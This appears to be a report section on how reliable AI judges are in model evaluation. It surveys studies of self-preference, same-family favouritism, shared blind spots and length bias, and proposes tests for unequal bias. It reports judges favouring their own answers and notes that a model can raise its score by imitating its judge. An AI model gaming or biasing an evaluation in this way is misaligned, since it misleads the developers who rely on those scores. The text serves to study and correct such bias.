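There is good evidence that AI judges favour their own answers when ranking overall quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges did this, including those whose answers ranked poorly. Because the comparison uses rankings of the same answer, a model can't seem biased because it writes better answers. The favouritism persisted without a rubric. The judges didn't know which model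 had written each answer, and telling them reduced the effect slightly, so hiding names is not a remedy.

Awuni and colleagues found a smaller effect between models from the same family. Judges supported answers from another model in their family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than outside judges did, and controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce the effect. Judges also found the wording of these answers easier to predict, and controlling for this removed 61 per cent of the effect, which suggests that familiarity contributes to it. The choice of judges also changed 18.5 per cent of results compared with a panel balanced across families.

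Studies of narrower questions have found little favouritism. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful sign of it among three judges marking short answers. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), judges recorded specific behaviours in chatbots' replies to people with suicidal thoughts. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the other judges 98.5 per cent of the time on replies from its own company's chatbots and 98.9 per cent on the rest. A judge has less room to favour a familiar style when it only has to record whether something happened.

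Blind spots are harder to study because all the judges may miss the same fault. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a cheaper kind of scoring model had confidently judged wrong. The language models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. Some of these "mistakes" may be errors in the human labels, since the written criterion could clearly support the judges' answer. Where the labels are right, the result means that judges from different developers can agree and all be wrong.

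AI judges may also share tendencies that people don't have. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People may have considered whether the length was justified. Adding more AI judges would not correct this difference.

The direct evidence therefore supports the worry about favouritism better than the worry that a model family has its own blind spots. To test for blind spots, a developer could plant staff-confirmed faults in answers from several families and check whether judges miss them more often in answers from their own family. The planted faults should include ones that the judge itself commits, such as guessing a password, because a judge may not recognise its own habits as wrong.

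### Whether a steady bias cancels out

A developer could accept all this and still prefer an AI judge to people, because a bias that affects both versions equally cancels out when the developer compares them. This argument works well when a judge is harsh or lenient overall. In *GIM*, five judges produced almost the same estimates of the models' abilities, with a correlation of 0.996, and no model moved more than five places in the ranking when the judge changed. However, a wide range of ability among the models raises this correlation, as it does with human raters, and two nearly equal versions could still change places.

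A consistent AI judge can still rank two versions wrongly if its bias favours one of them. Suppose the new version is 0.1 points worse than the old one but writes warmer replies, and the judge's bias towards warmth adds 0.2 points to its score. The developer will measure an improvement of 0.1. If the developer compares 10,000 pairs of answers and the differences have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.02. The wrong result will look certain, and repeating the comparison with the same judge will reproduce it.

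This is especially likely when the same judge also supplied feedback for training, as GPT-4o's users did with their clicks. A version can also score higher just by becoming more like the judge. Using a different judge for the release review would help only to the extent that its biases differ.

The developer can test for unequal bias by having people score a sample of both versions' answers. For each prompt, it calculates how much higher the judge scored one version than the other, then subtracts the same figure for the people's scores. If the results average zero, the judge favours neither version more than people do. If the results have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the developer needs about 1,200 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias of 0.2 points. The test will miss any bias that the judge and the people share.
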